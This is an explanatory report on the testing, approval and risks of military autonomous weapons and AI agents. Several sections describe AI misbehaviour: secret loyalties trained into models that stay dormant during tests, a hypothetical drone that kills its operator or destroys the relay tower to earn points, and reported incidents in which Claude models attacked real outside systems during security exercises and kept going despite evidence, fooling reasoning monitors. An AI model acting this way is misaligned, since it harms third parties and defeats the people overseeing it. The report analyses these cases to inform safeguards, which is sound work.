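The saboteur could also be on the weapon's own side. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a few people could use AI to seize power in their own country. One way to do this is to give an AI system a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve its official owner but actually works for somebody else.

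In one scenario, a few senior people at an AI company or in a government control how its AI systems are trained, and build in a loyalty to themselves that stays dormant during tests. As AI does more of the work of developing AI, these systems can pass the loyalty on to their successors, with fewer employees around to notice. The armed forces eventually adopt the systems, and at a chosen moment the weapons obey the plotters instead of their lawful commanders. The plotters may not need the whole force, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army hesitated.

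A leader who wants to bomb protesters or a parliament has always needed willing crews, and the argument depends on autonomous weapons changing that. In February 2011, two Libyan air force colonels flew their Mirage jets to Malta and said they had been ordered to bomb protesters. But crews don't always refuse. Chilean pilots bombed their own presidential palace during the coup of September 1973.

Even a modest chance of refusal can be a problem for plotters. Suppose an attack needs 20 people, and each has a one-in-ten chance of refusing or raising the alarm. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 take part is only about 12 per cent. In practice, plotters pick people they trust, and soldiers watch what their comrades do, so the real chance could be much higher. Uncrewed jets still need people to fuel and arm them, but those people may not know the target. If the software had a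 hidden loyalty to the plotters, there might be nobody who both knew about the attack and could refuse to carry it out.

Armed forces buy from many suppliers, which limits how many weapons plotters at one company could control. Davidson and colleagues recommend this, and also want no single person to direct too many military AI systems. Having many suppliers would protect less if most of a fleet ran one company's software, as the US Air Force's uncrewed jets may after it picks a main supplier. And if a few battalions can be enough for a coup, the share of the force that runs one supplier's software might be enough too.

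The objection that code review would catch a secret loyalty is stronger for today's weapons. A target recogniser can distinguish a tank from a truck, but it holds no information about who the lawful commander is. A secret loyalty would therefore probably have to sit in the ordinary code that checks orders, where a reviewer could find it. Review is much less help with a large trained model that interprets instructions, because nobody can identify its loyalties by reading its internal numbers. The danger is therefore greater for future systems in which a general-purpose model plans missions or commands other machines.

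Authority is also divided among the different people who write the software, approve the weapon, load it and order the attack. The directive's senior reviews make it harder to get a compromised weapon approved, but the reviewers all work under the same president and would be relying on tests that a hidden loyalty would be designed to pass. Their approval also doesn't limit who can give the weapon orders afterwards. Requiring codes from two separate headquarters would, but an enemy could then disarm the fleet by cutting off either one.

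Davidson and colleagues describe a mechanism but give no example of it in a real weapon, and there appears to be no public one. Researchers can already train hidden triggers into models, which is part of the mechanism, but it would be much harder to build in a loyalty that lasts through several generations of software and takes effect at the right moment. The main argument for precautions now is that it would be far easier to require several suppliers and separate control of orders before a fleet comes to depend on one company.

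### The drone that "killed its operator"

The best-known story about a military AI turning on its own side never happened, and it involves no saboteur. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. He described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites, with a human operator making the final decision. In his account, when the operator said no, the drone killed the operator, who was "keeping it from accomplishing its objective". After being trained not to do that, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders (Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* quotes the remarks).

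The story spread widely, and on 2 June the society added a notice saying that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," Hamilton said, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. The Air Force also denied that any such simulation had taken place (Silicon UK's *US Air Force Denies Simulated AI Drone ‘Attacked’ Operator*). Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible, and Stratton and Kehrt, writing for the military news site The War Horse, note that the correction didn't rule it out.

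In an example with invented numbers, a drone finds ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and its operator forbids it to attack three of them.

| What the drone does | Points for sites | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Kills the operator, then attacks every site | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Destroys the tower, then attacks every site | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The designers added the 50-point penalty to protect the operator, and it works. But they didn't think of the tower, so the highest score now comes from destroying it. AI researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming, and have seen many harmless examples in games and simulations.

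Penalizing attacks on the tower would close only that loophole. A better rule gives points only for attacks the operator has approved, so that cutting the link earns nothing. Even then, the drone could score more by showing the operator misleading evidence.

For any of this to happen, the drone's software would have to connect the operator's refusals with its score and be able to attack things that aren't on its target list. The terminal guidance on a Molniya can't do either. The thought experiment is a useful warning about how to train software that plans its own missions, but it isn't evidence of how any existing weapon behaves.

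### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

There is evidence of AI models doing harm while pursuing an assigned task, though it comes from computer security. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside organisations' computers during security exercises. Each model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. The instructions also didn't say which systems it was allowed to attack.

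Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded malicious code to a widely used public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed the code, and the model used passwords or keys leaked by one of them to enter a real security company's database. This was in effect a small supply-chain attack, and the model repeatedly wrote during it that it was in a simulation.

Researchers then re-ran the model from points in the middle of the incident, with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies given the same evidence without the earlier history were much more likely to identify the systems as real.

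Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. An internal research model tested whether its surroundings were real and wrongly concluded it was inside a copy of the entire internet. It eventually realised its mistake and stopped, but in most re-runs it kept going.

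Anthropic had first reported three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At the time, it thought they were closer to operational failures because the models had written that they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that judgement and blamed the models for interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue and for pursuing the task recklessly. It found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the exercise. A search of about 481 million other records found no other incident as serious.

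This can also happen without a wrong belief about the internet connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two later models. These figures don't show how often the models would fail in everyday use, let alone in weapons, because the task was a simulation that researchers designed to tempt them.

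A missile's seeker could not behave like this because it can take only a few kinds of action during a short flight. The models worked for 10 to 34 hours with general-purpose tools, had orders to attack something, and ran without their usual safeguards. Software that plans military operations is a closer comparison. One example is Maven, which reportedly includes a version of Claude. There is no public sign that Maven has done anything similar, and people still approve strikes planned with it.

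But air forces already mix real and simulated elements in exercises. In 2026, collaborative combat aircraft fired live missiles at "digital targets". If more capable software ran such an exercise, it might treat an actual aircraft as a simulated target. Telling the software that everything it detects is part of an exercise would be a poor safeguard, and the Anthropic incidents suggest it could make matters worse. It would be safer to load only dummy missiles, or to use an interlock that blocks live release outside a fixed area, because both work regardless of how the software classifies what it detects.

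People who supervise such software also need to be careful about trusting its explanations. Anthropic tested monitoring programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. These programs would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the targets as simulated. An operator who asked an uncrewed jet's software to justify firing could be misled in the same way.

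## What testing can and cannot show

Armed forces test a weapon to find dangerous faults before using it in war. Tests are good at finding faults that appear often or that someone thought to look for, but much worse at finding faults that appear once in 1,000 attacks or only in conditions nobody tried.

### From the desk to the front

Testing usually starts with the software alone. Engineers read the code, run automatic checks on each part, and measure a trained recogniser's error rates on pictures that were not used to train it. These tests are cheap and can cover cases that are hard to arrange in flight. An engineer could have tested the F-22's behaviour at the International Date Line by typing in two longitudes. But somebody has to think of each case first, and ten conditions with five values each make nearly ten million combinations.

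Developers then run the software in a simulation, where it can carry out thousands of attacks overnight. After that, they connect the weapon's real computer and sensors to laboratory equipment that feeds them artificial signals. This can show that the processor is too slow or that two suppliers' parts don't work together. Laboratory tests are less likely to reveal problems caused by weather and maintenance, such as the moisture in the B-2's sensors.

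A firing on a test range adds real weather, vibration and release from an aircraft. It can also reveal mistakes in preparing the weapon. The first Golden Horde flight, for example, showed that the software had been loaded improperly. But firings are expensive, so few are done. Safety staff also keep bystanders away, and a firing with no fishing boat on the range cannot show whether the missile would attack one.

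In operational trials, military users run the system instead of engineers, in conditions closer to war. These trials can show that people misread a display or trust it too much. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces several military accidents to decisions that software developers made long before, often with little input from the people who would use the system. In one case, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's combat system had recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The large screens in the control room did not show altitude. A trial with a crew under realistic pressure might have exposed that weakness.

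Monitoring in service provides by far the most data. If 100 jets each fly 30 times, they make 3,000 flights, more than most test programmes could afford. Rare faults therefore often appear first in service, where they can kill people. Someone still has to record what each weapon did and find out what it hit, which is hard when drones send back no video.

### Trained software in an F-16

The best public example of this process on a combat aircraft is the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School can program to handle like other aircraft. The software began in simulation, where a trained program beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a dogfight in August 2020. In December 2022, four teams loaded their programs into the real jet, which flew against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. The programme manager reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based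 results", according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

The following year, the X-62A flew dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, writes that safety pilots on board could switch the software off but never had to during the dogfights.

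The aircraft also has an older safety system that monitors more than 200 limits. The Air Current, an aviation news site, describes the conditions in which the AI had control as "tightly constrained". AFRL reported that these protections allowed the teams to change a program and fly it again within hours. The tests show that trained software can fly a fighter in close combat, but because of the protections, they are weaker evidence of how the software would behave in an uncrewed jet without a safety pilot.

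*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) listed what the X-62A tests still left out, including real sensors, contested surroundings and opponents that don't cooperate. The Air Force addressed the first of these in April 2026, when software on the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 training jet. It made 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) calls them successful. DefenseScoop does not report how many intercepts the software attempted, so readers cannot calculate a success rate from its article. The software also had only one known aircraft to find, and there were no airliners it could mistake for the target.

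The Air Force can now run more of these flights because it has converted several ordinary F-16s for them. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying one of the converted jets, with a human on the loop.

#### A limit the software cannot override

Testers can worry less about an unpredictable program if something simpler restrains it. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested such a restraint on the X-62A. Their program, Guardrails, keeps calculating whether the aircraft could still return to safe flight with a stored backup manoeuvre. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup:

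command sent = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command

When the aircraft is well inside the limits, *λ* is 0 and the pilot has full control. *λ* rises as the aircraft approaches a limit, and at 1 the backup takes over completely. In 14 tests over five flights, Guardrails kept the jet within limits on altitude, area and the force of its turns, even when the pilot deliberately tried to exceed them.

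Those tests used a human pilot, so they don't show how well Guardrails would restrain an AI agent. The mathematical guarantee also depends on an accurate model of the aircraft. If the guarantee holds, a similar program could keep an uncrewed jet inside its permitted area whatever the main software does. The program could not correct a wrong choice of target within that area, because it has no information about whether a vehicle is a tank or a tractor.

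### How much a clean record proves

Fourteen passes out of 14 sounds convincing, but a fairly unreliable system could achieve it by luck. Suppose a weapon fails in a share *p* of its attacks. The chance that one attack succeeds is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent attacks all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which a perfect record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

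(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. For 30 or more trials it is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The bound is not an estimate of the weapon's true failure rate, which may well be close to zero after 30 clean firings. But a weapon that failed in 9.5 per cent of attacks would have a one-in-20 chance of passing all 30 tests. If an air force then fired 500 of these weapons, it could expect nearly 50 failures.

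To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 firings without a failure. That is six times the number of LRASMs the US Navy had received by December 2026. If one firing fails, they need about 4,700 firings in total. The Navy's main public test of the current LRASM, in March 2024, involved four missiles. Even if all four worked perfectly, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 53 per cent.

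The formula also assumes that the trials resemble the attacks the weapon will make in war. Thirty firings in clear weather give a bound only for clear weather. If only two of them had a civilian ship in view, testers have just two trials of whether the missile avoids civilian ships, and the bound for failing to avoid them is 78 per cent. Repeating one firing 30 times, with the same software, target and approach, may provide little more information than a single trial.

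Testers can collect more trials without firing more missiles. An aircraft can carry a missile's seeker past ships for hours while engineers record which ones the software would have attacked. This could produce thousands of identifications, although 100 looks at the same ferry aren't 100 independent trials.

The bound ignores everything engineers know about the design. That is a fair objection for a steel part, because decades of experience with the material are good evidence that it won't break. The objection is weaker for a trained recogniser, because engineers can't predict its mistakes from its design. Experience with self-driving cars supports this caution. They have covered far more miles than any weapon will fly in tests, yet GCSP's *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* (2026), from a security policy centre in Geneva, lists hidden faults and poor handling of uncertainty among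 the problems that AI weapons will share with these cars.

### What simulation adds

Data from real combat aircraft are scarce, expensive and often secret, so developers do much of the software's training and testing in simulation. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) explains that more of what software learns in simulation carries over to a real aircraft if the simulator closely reproduces that aircraft, its sensors and its weapons.

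Simulating a million attacks would give a very precise estimate of the software's failure rate, but only in the simulated world. Suppose the software fails once in 10,000 simulated attacks, but the simulator leaves out sea haze. If there is haze in 2 per cent of real attacks and the software fails in half of those, its real failure rate is about 1 per cent, which is 100 times higher. Running more simulations without haze would not reveal the error.

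Real firings can check the simulator, but if testers record only hits and misses, they would still need about 300 firings to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one failure from a fault that occurs in 1 per cent of attacks. They can learn much more from each flight by comparing details with the simulation, such as how far away the camera first detected the ship. A difference in that distance could reveal the missing haze after a few flights, even if every missile hit.

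Test software can be faulty too. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) describes a simulated group of drones and ground vehicles that needed authorisation before a mission. One run did not finish, and there were extreme delays, which the researchers first blamed on the timing of confirmations from a sensor. When they audited the recordings, they found that the test software had caused both problems. Test software that hides a real fault would be harder to discover, because people rarely investigate a pass. The study also used a script in place of a human supervisor, so it could not measure how long a person would take to give approval.

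### Failures in recent American trials

Tests of separate parts can also miss faults that appear only when the parts work together. In July 2025, a drone boat stalled during a US Navy test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, a second drone boat hit it, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. The American companies Saronic and BlackSea had built the boats. In a test a few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing that boat's captain into the sea.

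Reuters reported both accidents in August 2025. Its source blamed human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. The Pentagon paused a contract with L3Harris, which had supplied software involved in the collision. An L3Harris executive would not discuss the accident but said the company stood behind the safety of its product.

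The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen drone boats using Anduril's software had stopped working during a Navy exercise that May, and that sailors had warned of a risk to life. A ground test that summer also damaged the engine of the company's Fury jet, now called the YFQ-44A. Anduril replied that such problems are typical of weapons development and don't point to fundamental flaws in its technology.

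That reply is partly convincing. A programme that has no failures may be avoiding difficult tests, and there is no report that any of these boats attacked anything. But a failure is useful only if engineers find its cause and repeat the test in the same conditions. The companies' public replies do not show that their engineers did this.

The boat accidents matter for collaborative combat aircraft because the Air Force also wants to run one company's software on another's vehicle. Two aircraft types and three mission software suppliers make six combinations, and a good record for one is only partial evidence about the others. Four of the first jets are now in their largest evaluations so far, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet*.

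### When the software changes

A test result applies to the software version that testers used. Across the X-62A's 21 test flights, engineers made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, or about 5,000 lines per flight. The flights therefore can't count as 21 trials of one program.

After changing a system, engineers normally run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that nothing has got worse. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 required regression tests for a weapon's critical safety features, and further tests of any new or revised way of operating. The Congressional Research Service interprets the current policy as requiring new tests when, for example, machine learning changes how a system operates.

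Those rules leave room for judgement about how much to repeat. A reasonable division might look like this:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New colours on the operator's map | Automatic checks, and a short trial with users |
| A new ship in the target library | Recognition of that ship and of others that resemble it |
| A lower score for accepting a target | All recognition tests, because false alarms may rise |
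| A retrained recogniser | All recognition tests, then flights with the real sensor |
| Another company's mission software | Nearly everything, including the check for human consent |

A retrained recogniser needs to be tested on more than the objects it was retrained to detect. Developers may only want it to detect bombers covered in tyres, but training adjusts internal numbers that it also uses for every other object, so it could become worse at recognising airliners even as it improves on bombers.

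No armed force could repeat 3,000 firings after every update. Armed forces can reuse earlier evidence for the parts of a weapon that have not changed, if engineers can explain why the update doesn't affect those parts. Explaining this may be easy for a small correction to a written rule, such as the fix to Patriot's clock, but it is much harder for a retrained model.

AI now makes these changes faster. A Pentagon instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software", which took effect on 8 September 2026, encourages developers to use AI. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the instruction treats AI-written code as "unverified input", which must go through the same review and security tests as code written by people. A human must approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical or security-critical functions. Developers remain accountable for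 the result and must record which AI models, versions and important datasets they used, which would help investigators trace a fault to its source.

These are sensible rules for writing code, but the procedures Harper describes don't settle how many test flights an updated weapon needs. Human review could also become a bottleneck. At 200 lines an hour, one reviewer would need 500 hours to read 100,000 lines. A programme that uses AI to save time could lose much of that time to review, or its reviewers could start approving changes without reading them properly.

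### Software that plans and delegates

An AI agent can change even if nobody installs an update, because it may remember earlier work or start using new sources. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which agents scan intelligence and present options to commanders, and promised to test it rigorously. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, August 2026) examines whether current methods could fulfil such a promise. It covers agents that help headquarters plan and direct operations, but not ordinary image recognisers or software that follows fixed rules.

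The researchers collected 240 testing practices from 26 mostly American, British and NATO documents, and identified eight assumptions on which the practices depend. They put these into four groups:

- Testers can describe in advance what the system may do and what information it will receive.
- The system stays the same between the tests and its use.
- Results for separate parts still apply when the parts work together.
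- A human operator can supervise the system effectively.

Agents weaken all eight assumptions. For example, an agent might choose its own sources, so testers can't list its inputs beforehand. It might also pass part of a task to another agent, whose answer could be correct on its own but conflict with the rest of the plan.

Long tasks make this worse because each step uses the result of the one before. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and never corrects a mistake, it completes a 50-step task without error only about 61 per cent of the time. A real agent may correct some of its mistakes, but it may also base an otherwise consistent plan on an early one. Testers therefore have to examine the whole sequence of actions as well as the final answer.

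Richard and colleagues divide the case for trusting a system into a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. A headquarters might claim that an agent gives sound advice and cite 1,000 successful exercises as evidence. The evidence may be genuine, but the argument fails if the agent has since gained access to a new database. An official could then complete every required test and still have little reason to expect the agent to behave the same way in a war.

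The proposed remedy is for developers to make narrower claims instead of claiming that an agent is safe in general. They could define a limited mission, measure how much the agent's behaviour varies between runs, and add constraints that software enforces during the mission. Guardrails is one such constraint on an aircraft. The evidence would also expire under set conditions, such as the addition of a new data source, and the agent would then have to be tested again.

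The paper is an analysis of documents, supported by about a dozen interviews. The researchers didn't test any agents themselves, and they acknowledge that secret programmes may already have filled some of the gaps. The main argument is still persuasive because it depends on how agents work, not on a particular model's error rate. More capable models might make fewer mistakes, but testers would still need a reason to believe that last month's results apply today.

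### The office that checks the tests

In the United States, the armed services run most operational tests of their own weapons. DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, reviews their plans and independently reports on the results. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. The office had employed 94 people, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

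The official reason for the cuts was to get weapons to troops faster. The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), describes some of the office's work as redundant or beyond what the law requires, and says that it slowed delivery. Hegseth also expected to save $300 million a year (Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025)). In June 2026 a presidential memorandum on AI went further, calling for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also called for AI to be reliable and controllable, but War on the Rocks, a defence website, points out that it gave no office responsibility for ensuring this and directed no money to the work.

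Delay can lead to deaths, as it did at Dhahran, where Patriot software arrived late. Removing duplicated paperwork would be an easy way to save time, and GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle. The group that oversees tests of aircraft and other air weapons went from 14 civilian posts to four, then back up to six by January 2026. Across the office, there were about three programmes for each civilian post before the cuts and nearly four afterwards, even though the office had removed a third of the programmes from its list.

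The office also lost outside help soon after the order, when the Pentagon stopped all the work that the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre, was doing for it (CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*). According to GAO, a stoppage on a support contract disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months. Staff told GAO that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings.

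This leaves fewer independent people to notice when a test was too easy or a conclusion goes beyond the evidence. It does not mean that the services have stopped testing, or that any particular weapon is unsafe. Former defence officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* expected faster fielding but weaker oversight.

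The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). But a draft defence law that a Senate committee approved in June would give the office the added responsibility of ensuring that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses. Testing against such opponents is especially demanding because someone has to keep inventing new disguises and forms of jamming, and then repeat the trials.

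Outsiders can also see less of the office's work. By August 2026 it had removed all its public reports from its website, and two members of Congress wrote to Hegseth demanding an explanation (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). Much of what the public knows about tests of the current LRASM came from one of those reports.

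## How autonomous weapons are approved, bought and fielded

For most autonomous weapons in the United States, Directive 3000.09 requires senior Pentagon officials to decide whether test results are good enough for the weapon to enter service. Three officials must approve the weapon before full development starts, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. In 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite this policy, and a Senate committee tried to put much of it into law. The Pentagon also began to set up a new command to get uncrewed weapons into service faster.

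### Two reviews

The Pentagon's policy chief and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking American officer, take part in both reviews. The head of research and engineering joins them for the first review, and the head of acquisition for the second. A working group of lawyers, testers, AI specialists and military staff supports them and can advise a service on whether its weapon needs a review.

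The first review deals mostly with designs and plans, and the second with evidence. The table gives the main points of the 2023 text issued by the U.S. Department of Defense.

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design leaves room for it | Demonstrations have shown that commanders and operators can exercise it |
| Failures and tampering | The design reduces the risk | The protections are in place, and someone is monitoring for new risks |
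| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Testers have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished a full review |

At the first review, the officials must also verify that the weapon will operate only within the time and area its commander intends, and that its design and planned use account for the risk to anyone who isn't a target.

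The directive calls for a standard of testing that fits the harm a mistaken attack could do, but its criteria include no numbers, such as a maximum false-alarm rate or a minimum number of test firings. This is sensible, because a missile for the open ocean and a drone for a city don't need the same evidence. But it means an outsider can't tell from approval alone how reliable a weapon is.

In a major programme, "formal development" begins only when the Pentagon commits to full engineering work, so a company can build and fly prototypes before the first review. But sending a prototype to war counts as fielding, so it requires the second review even if the weapon is called experimental.

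It is hard to judge how strict the reviews are in practice. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the Pentagon has said little about which weapons have been reviewed. A law passed in December 2024 requires annual reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, but the details may not become public.

### Exemptions, updates and waivers

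Many weapons never need a senior review. The biggest exemption is for semi-autonomous weapons, which presumably covers LRASM if the Navy is right to call it semi-autonomous. The exemption applies only if the weapon has no mode meant for autonomous operation. A drone with both modes needs approval even if it defaults to the semi-autonomous one and its users never switch.

Supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles are also exempt. The 2023 text added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. Unlike the older exemption, it isn't limited to sudden or massed attacks. If read broadly, this exemption could let an uncrewed jet choose and shoot at enemy aircraft that threaten another uncrewed jet, without senior review of that function. Pentagon lawyers may read "defending" more narrowly. A fourth exemption covers non-lethal weapons, such as jammers, that don't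 use physical force and act only against equipment.

An exempt weapon must still go through testing and legal review, and must allow for human judgement. Its programme must also record why the exemption applies, once before development and again before fielding.

An approved weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. Such changes probably include deploying target-recognition software outside the region whose vehicles it was trained on, but not a correction like the one to Patriot's clock.

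Reviewing every substantial change to an autonomous weapon could create a lot of work. Officials approve each type of weapon rather than each unit, so 10,000 more copies of the same drone don't add reviews. But suppose the Pentagon has 40 autonomous types, and each changes substantially twice a year. Two reviews per change would make 160 a year, or about three a week. Officials would need to delegate reviews, slow down updates, or count fewer changes as substantial.

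The directive also lets any of the officials involved ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause doesn't cover the directive's separate requirements for testing and human judgement, so even an urgently needed weapon is supposed to meet those. The clause sets no expiry date for a waiver.

### Why this is not a "human in the loop" rule

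Many people believe that American policy requires a human in the loop, and Pentagon officials have encouraged the belief. *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an article from the Washington news site NOTUS, quotes one official as saying that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

The Pentagon's directive allows weapons to select targets themselves if senior officials approve them. A weapon that waits for a person to choose each target is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review. If every weapon had to work that way, senior officials would have almost nothing to review. The reviews exist because the Pentagon wanted a way to approve weapons that select their own targets. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision, told reporters at the time that the directive "does not prohibit the development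 of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which people can exercise before launch. An officer who sends a weapon to hunt radars might judge that only enemy radars are operating in the area, limit the search to 20 minutes and remove one type of radar from the target list because a neutral country also uses it. These are decisions about the use of force, even though nobody will see the radar that the weapon attacks. The directive leaves the people in charge to judge whether such decisions are enough, which depends on how well the officer knows the area.

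The official who spoke to NOTUS may have been describing what American forces do today. Commanders can set stricter rules than the directive does, and the Air Force has done so by promising that only a human operator will decide when a collaborative combat aircraft releases a weapon. The Air Force could withdraw that promise without any change to the directive.

### The order to rewrite the directive

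The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, contained the order and also required the Pentagon to review the policy every year. No new text appears to have been made public by early December, so the Pentagon may have missed the 90-day deadline or issued a version it hasn't released. A law passed in 2023 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive.

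The memorandum indicates only broadly what the new text might say. It calls for both faster deployment and controllable AI, and defines controllability as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. It holds commanders accountable. It doesn't mention "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the Pentagon could keep that phrase, define it or drop it. The memorandum also calls on defence and intelligence leaders to produce standard methods for testing AI within 120 days, but that request doesn't make anyone responsible for checking that each weapon passes.

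The memorandum immediately rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, along with "associated guidance". That guidance appears to include a framework that required agencies to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A similar promise appears in a separate document, the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned in a letter a week later that a rushed rewrite could lead to more friendly fire and civilian deaths (Gallego, 2026). He also warned that an accident with an autonomous weapon might lead a foreign government to close a base that American forces depend on. An enemy would then have a reason to cause such an accident, for example by tricking a poorly tested weapon into attacking a friendly town. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had studied this risk, but had received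 no reply when NOTUS published its article.

Frequent updates are reasonable. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be outdated in six months. Horowitz was less worried than Gallego about the rewrite, because armed forces have their own reasons to want reliable weapons. That holds for faults that make a weapon miss or crash, but it is less reassuring about false alarms, since a commander may not learn that a drone with no video link hit the wrong truck.

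The Pentagon reportedly revised its targeting doctrine in 2026 as well. Скубей wrote on the Russian site Life.ru on 26 June that Bloomberg had examined internal documents giving AI a larger role in choosing targets in future. The headline makes the stronger claim that the Pentagon is entrusting the choice to AI. This second-hand account doesn't make clear whether AI would sort intelligence and recommend targets, as Maven already does, or select them itself. Doctrine of this kind would not replace the directive's reviews.

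### The Senate committee's draft

On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence act, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), that would have put the directive's reviews into law. The Pentagon could then no longer have dropped them without Congress, as it can by changing the directive. The Arms Control Association traces most of the draft's rules on autonomy to a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted.

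The draft kept "appropriate levels of human judgment" and added that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona and former Navy pilot, was behind a provision with that aim, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, reported. The draft then listed what a weapon would need:

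- supervision by human operators
- a way to intervene or end an attack
- a fail-safe that allows manual control
- monitoring data for the people in control
- records of the data and logic behind target selection

As written, the first two items are much stricter than the directive, which lets senior officials approve a weapon that nobody can supervise after launch. A drone without a radio, like the later Russian V2Us, would have trouble meeting them. Their effect on a missile whose radio works at launch but fails ten minutes later is less clear. The missile would pass if the items only require a weapon to be built for supervision, but if they require that somebody be able to supervise it throughout the attack, it would fail, along with most of the weapons that armed forces want for places with heavy jamming.

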